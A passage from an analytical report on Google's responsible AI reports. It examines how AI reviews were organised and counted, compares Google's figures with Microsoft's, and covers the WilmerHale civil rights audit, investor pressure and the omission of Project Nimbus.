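The 2023 edition names neither the ATRC nor the Responsible Innovation team. It refers instead to "senior-management oversight", "central teams" and the AI Principles team that reviewed Bard. The old bodies may still have existed under other descriptions, but readers of the earlier editions could no longer tell who made the final decisions.

Google said it was making AI reviews part of its enterprise risk management, whose tools and records would support "first-line reviews" of AI issues. In risk management, the first line usually means the people who build or run a product, with specialist risk staff and auditors checking their work. Google expected the change to help it review more projects and comply with new rules such as the European Union's AI Act. Some product areas had also developed their own review processes.

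This could bring in more reviewers who know the product well, but it could also give more of the work to people who want the product to launch. Fox Business' source said that reviewers could already ask teams to test their products but could not make them do it. The source also said that the system had no deadlines unless a launch was pending, and that some reviewers had no technical background.

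In January 2024, weeks after the edition appeared, WIRED reported that Google was splitting up the Responsible Innovation team. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, the team's founder, Gennai, left, and 90% of the team moved to trust and safety, part of the global affairs division. Fox Business accurately describes the unit as "disbanded", but most of its staff stayed at Google. Google had already argued for such changes in the edition, writing that it was spreading AI Principles work across different functions to make its approach more comprehensive.

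The reviewers' new colleagues had relevant experience, since Trust and Safety had helped test Bard. But Fox Business' source claimed that, after the team was absorbed into other departments, assessments shifted from how a model might affect users to how it might affect Google's business. Harm to users often hurts the business too, because a chatbot that injures someone can bring a lawsuit and bad publicity. This is less likely when a harm is widespread but hard to notice, as with the stereotypes that had helped keep Imagen off the market in 2022.

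## What outsiders could check, and how they judged the reports

People outside Google could check some of what it reported by downloading the dataset of translated biographies, reading the licences for Dynamic World or looking up the limits on Celebrity Recognition. They could not see what had happened in the reviews of these products, and they learned of the dispute over Bard's review only through leaks to the press.

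It is also hard to tell what a review changed. In its 2019 report, Google described how Translate had begun to offer feminine and masculine versions of some sentences. Outsiders could confirm this by typing the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor", but they could not tell whether Google would have made the change without a review. In its mid-2022 post, Google listed improvements to YouTube, Photos and its Gboard keyboard, and acknowledged that they "did not stem from AI Principles reviews".

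### How many reviews Google carried out

Google's first figure was clearer than most of its later ones. In December 2018, Kent Walker announced that the company had completed more than 100 reviews and that most cases had aligned with the AI Principles, as VentureBeat reported.

| Period | Figure | What Google counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to December 2018 | More than 100 | Reviews | VentureBeat |
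| Year to mid-2019 | "Hundreds" | AI-related projects | Google, 2019 report |
| Mid-2019 to late 2020 | "Hundreds" | AI-related projects | Google, 2020 report |
| 2021 | No total | | Google, 2021 edition |
| 2019 to mid-2022 | "Thousands" | AI Principles reviews | Google, mid-2022 post |
| 2022 | "Hundreds" | Ethics reviews by the central team | Google, 2022 edition |
| 2023 | More than 500, "more than doubled" from 2022 | AI Principles reviews | Google, 2023 edition |

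If the 2023 total was close to 500, the 2022 total was below about 250. That fits the "hundreds" in the 2022 edition but is hard to reconcile with the "thousands" in the mid-2022 post.

"Thousands" means at least 2,000 reviews. From the start of 2019 to mid-2022, that averages about 570 a year, which is probably more than Google carried out in 2023, the year it reported doubling them. If Google was carrying out fewer than 250 a year in 2022, it must have averaged about 625 in the previous three years, and the number must then have fallen by 60%. Google mentioned no such fall. Even if it carried out 900 reviews in 2023, the 2022 figure would be below 450, and three and a half years at that rate would give fewer than 1,600, still short of 2,000.

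The simplest of several innocent explanations is that the figures cover different reviewers. The "hundreds" in the 2022 edition are the central team's reviews, while the "thousands" may include those by the committees in Cloud, Health and other divisions. This explanation works only if the 2023 figure also covers just the central team, which Google doesn't specify.

Google may also have switched from counting projects to counting reviews. LaMDA alone went through eleven reviews. If the "hundreds" of projects were 300, and they averaged seven reviews each, the total would be 2,100 reviews. But at that rate, the 500 reviews of 2023 would have covered only about 70 projects, which seems low given that Google says it reviewed every generative AI project.

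A third possibility is that the mid-2022 figure includes informal consultations. In its 2020 report, Google distinguished formal reviews, meant for sensitive or unclear cases, from informal advice such as office hours. Someone compiling a total for a blog post might have added the two together.

Readers also can't learn much from the 2023 figure about AI other than generative AI. Most of that year's 500 reviews, meaning more than 250, concerned generative models. Generative AI could therefore account for the entire increase, and reviews of Google's other AI may not have grown at all.

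### What the totals leave out

None of the three editions defines what counts as a single review, and Google's examples vary widely. In its 2019 report, Google described reviewing a research paper on a speech system that could learn a new voice from relatively little data. Reviewers saw a risk of voice fraud but approved publication because the method needed high-quality recordings and listeners could still tell the copy from the real voice. Google planned to keep the code and models private.

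The same report covers Cloud AI Hub, a repository where outside organizations would share machine learning models. Google could not easily evaluate everything they uploaded, so it wrote special terms of service, planned a reputation system for contributors and promised to remove problematic content. This review and the review of a single paper may each have counted as one in the total, although this one covered a platform for an open-ended number of models.

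The number of reviews also depends on the stages of development at which they happen. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) describes assessing a model first on its own and again when a team builds it into a product, so one model used in ten products could go through eleven reviews.

No edition breaks the reviews down into approvals, conditional approvals and refusals. The 2022 edition comes closest, stating that the majority "are approved for launch if the reviewers' suggestions are applied", but this appears in a passage on ProFair consultations and may not describe all reviews. If it does, and there were 240 reviews, between 121 and 239 were approved on that condition. The rest could have been approved without conditions, sent back for rework or refused.

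A low refusal rate might mean that reviewers were lenient, or that teams had learned not to propose projects that would fail. But readers could have followed the rate from year to year and seen whether it fell in 2023, when Google was releasing generative AI quickly.

Google published much more exact figures about training. The 2022 edition reports that a network of volunteer advisers grew from 75 to 423 people in 98 offices. In the mid-2022 post, Google said that 248 employees from 23 teams had attended a workshop on the ethics of their products. The growth figures in that post are less useful. Google reported that reviews leading to a model card or data card had risen 68% but didn't give the starting number, so the rise could have been from 25 to 42 or from 100 to 168.

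The editions also lack independent verification. Croak and Gennai described the 2022 edition as "our assessment of our progress". In the 2023 edition, Google withheld some details of its fairness testing for security reasons. That may be justified, but an auditor bound by confidentiality could have examined the details and reported whether the testing was adequate.

### Microsoft's figures and Google's later reports

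Microsoft published its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* in May 2024, a few months after Google's 2023 edition. It reported that about 900 cases had gone to its Sensitive Uses programme since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. About 70% of the 2023 cases concerned generative AI.

Microsoft also explains that a system qualifies for the programme if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's two totals are easy to reconcile, since they leave about 600 cases for the previous three and a half years, or roughly 170 a year.

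Microsoft's 300 cases included only higher-risk uses, while Google's 500 reviews covered every generative AI project, including low-risk ones. Google's higher total therefore does not show that it was more thorough. Microsoft's number is easier to interpret because readers know what it measures, but they still can't tell from it how often reviewers stopped something.

Google stopped giving a review total after 2023 and began reporting the number of tests instead. In its February 2025 report, Google said its content red team, whose members try to provoke harmful outputs, had conducted more than 150 exercises. A year later, it reported more than 350 in 2025 alone. These figures suggest that testing expanded greatly, but they don't show whether any test delayed or prevented a launch.

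The later reports include outside assessments. In 2025 Google reported certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for its Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace. A third party had also rated Google Cloud AI "mature" for its readiness under that standard and the US risk framework. Such assessments can establish that a company has sound procedures, but they are weaker evidence about a particular decision, because the company can still overrule its reviewers.

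The 2026 report names outside evaluators of Google's models, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, and says the UK AI Security Institute received early access. This is closer to an independent check than anything in the three editions, because outsiders could test a model themselves. The report does not set out their findings.

### The civil rights audit

Outside lawyers were examining how Google governed AI while it was writing the 2021 and 2022 editions. Alphabet hired the law firm WilmerHale in September 2021 to audit Google's effect on civil rights. The lawyers interviewed more than 200 employees, read internal policies and procedures, and consulted over a dozen civil rights organizations and other outside groups. WilmerHale's *Report On Google Civil Rights Audit*, published on 3 March 2023, covers the workplace, content moderation, advertising, AI and philanthropy.

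The section on AI takes up less than two pages. The auditors looked at the staffing and training of the teams that applied the AI Principles, and at how those teams assessed risk. They called the principles "important guideposts" and recommended that Google keep building a "mature, sustainable governance framework" for civil rights issues in all its AI products. The wording suggests they considered the framework unfinished.

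They made two main recommendations. The central teams should be able to extend their work across the whole company and should know individual products well. Staff in the product areas should learn to spot risks, pass new or complex problems to the central teams and put safeguards in place.

This partly supports the changes Google described in the 2023 edition, which moved more of the reviewing towards product teams. But the auditors also wanted "centralized oversight", and ten months later Google split up its central review team. Most of the reviewers moved to trust and safety, which also works across products, so Google may have kept that oversight in another form.

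Elsewhere in its report, WilmerHale recommended that Google review whether YouTube's rules adequately address deliberate misgendering, and suggested permanently suspending advertisers who repeatedly make unreliable political claims. The AI section is less specific and names no product, launch decision or refusal. It therefore supports Google's claim that a review system existed, but doesn't show how well the system worked in any particular case.

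The auditors had unusual access but were not fully independent of Google. Alphabet chose and hired the firm, WilmerHale, which worked closely with Alphabet's lawyers and left confidential, proprietary and privileged material out of the published report. WilmerHale had also advised at least two technology companies during their sales to Google, according to a news article reposted by Entireweb. But the lead auditor, Debo Adegbile, had served on the US Commission on Civil Rights, and the firm's published criticisms were detailed enough for Google to act on.

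WilmerHale calls the audit voluntary. Reuters' *Civil rights audit at Google proposes better tackling of hate speech, misinformation* (2023) adds that it followed pressure from advocates. Some of that pressure came from shareholders. The investor coalition ICCR (2023) lists a resolution asking Alphabet for an independent racial equity audit. The sponsors withdrew the resolution after reaching an agreement with the company.

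### Judgments of the reports and of Google's openness

Few outsiders have judged the three editions, and press criticism of later reports is easier to find. *Google releases responsible AI report while removing its anti-weapons pledge* (2025), an article reposted by JikGuard, argued that the most notable thing about the February 2025 report could be its omission of weapons and surveillance. Szczepanski (2026), in *Gemini*, described the following year's report as largely aimed at reassuring users and policymakers, and noted that it contained no explicit position on copyright.

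The first criticism cannot apply to the 2021 to 2023 editions, because they all print the clauses on weapons and surveillance. The second fits them better, because Google chose all the cases they include, even the difficult ones such as Imagen and Lookout.

Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme, scores technology companies on the policies they publish about governance, freedom of expression and privacy. Its 2022 scorecard covered 14 large digital platforms, including Google, and gave none a passing grade. The scorecard measures public commitments and disclosure across a whole company, so a low score does not mean that Google's AI reviews were poor.

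Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* is closer to the subject. The researchers score developers on what they disclose about their AI models. When asked how it acquired its training data, Google said it used "most of these industry methods" and listed kinds of data, such as public web documents, code, images, audio and video. The researchers gave the answer zero points because Google had not named the methods.

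Google's system card for Bard in the 2023 edition has a similar list. For instance, it states that Gemini Pro was trained on images, but not whether Google licensed them, collected them from websites or took them from its own services. The Stanford score concerns a later disclosure, but it shows how a long answer can still omit where the training data came from.

Shareholders have also asked Alphabet to disclose more about AI. At the 2024 annual meeting, the investment firm Arjuna Capital proposed that the company report on the risks of misinformation created with generative AI. The board opposed it, arguing that Google's existing policies and reporting already addressed the issue. The proposal received roughly 18% of the vote.

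The overall vote understates the proposal's support among ordinary investors. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, controlled about 51% of the votes through special shares. If both voted against the proposal, more than a third of the remaining votes were in favour. Investors who wanted more disclosure could embarrass the board, but they had almost no chance of passing a proposal it opposed.

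### Project Nimbus

The editions also omit Project Nimbus, one of Google's most disputed contracts. Israel chose Google and Amazon in 2021 for the contract, worth about $1.2 billion, to provide cloud computing to government bodies. In 2022 The Intercept reported that training documents for Nimbus users described Google tools for detecting faces, tracking objects and analysing sentiment. Critics feared that Israel could use such services to surveil Palestinians or for military operations.

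The New York Times reported in December 2024 that before Google signed the contract, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants had warned that its services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank. In 2025 The Intercept reported that Google had expected limited insight into how Israel used the technology. According to these accounts, BSR, the nonprofit that had assessed Celebrity Recognition, recommended keeping AI tools away from sensitive users such as the military.

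Google says it provides its ordinary commercial cloud to Israeli ministries under the Nimbus contract, and that the ministries must follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. It also says the work is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence services. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees over protests against the contract, saying they had disrupted its offices.

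The review system may not have covered the contract. According to the 2021 edition, Cloud's deal committee reviewed custom AI that went beyond Google's generally available products. A government's purchase of standard cloud services, including ready-made image analysis, might not have triggered that review, even though a small custom AI project for a bank would have.

The AI Principles gave reviewers reason to look further. In the seventh objective, Google promised to consider the scale of a technology's use, its likely purpose, how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful one, and whether Google was supplying general-purpose tools or building something custom. If Google's description of Nimbus is right, the last factor counts in its favour, but the size of the contract and the identity of the customer are reasons for more caution.

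The surveillance framework in the 2022 edition would have raised the same concerns. Its safeguards include contractual limits, which Google would have struggled to enforce if it could not see how its customer used the tools.

Google may have had good reasons not to discuss Nimbus in its reports, since government contracts often involve confidential terms. But it could have said whether large sales of standard AI tools to governments went through an AI Principles review. In the 2023 edition, Google lists government-related projects among the areas that received particular attention, but it doesn't name any government customer or any condition it imposed on one.
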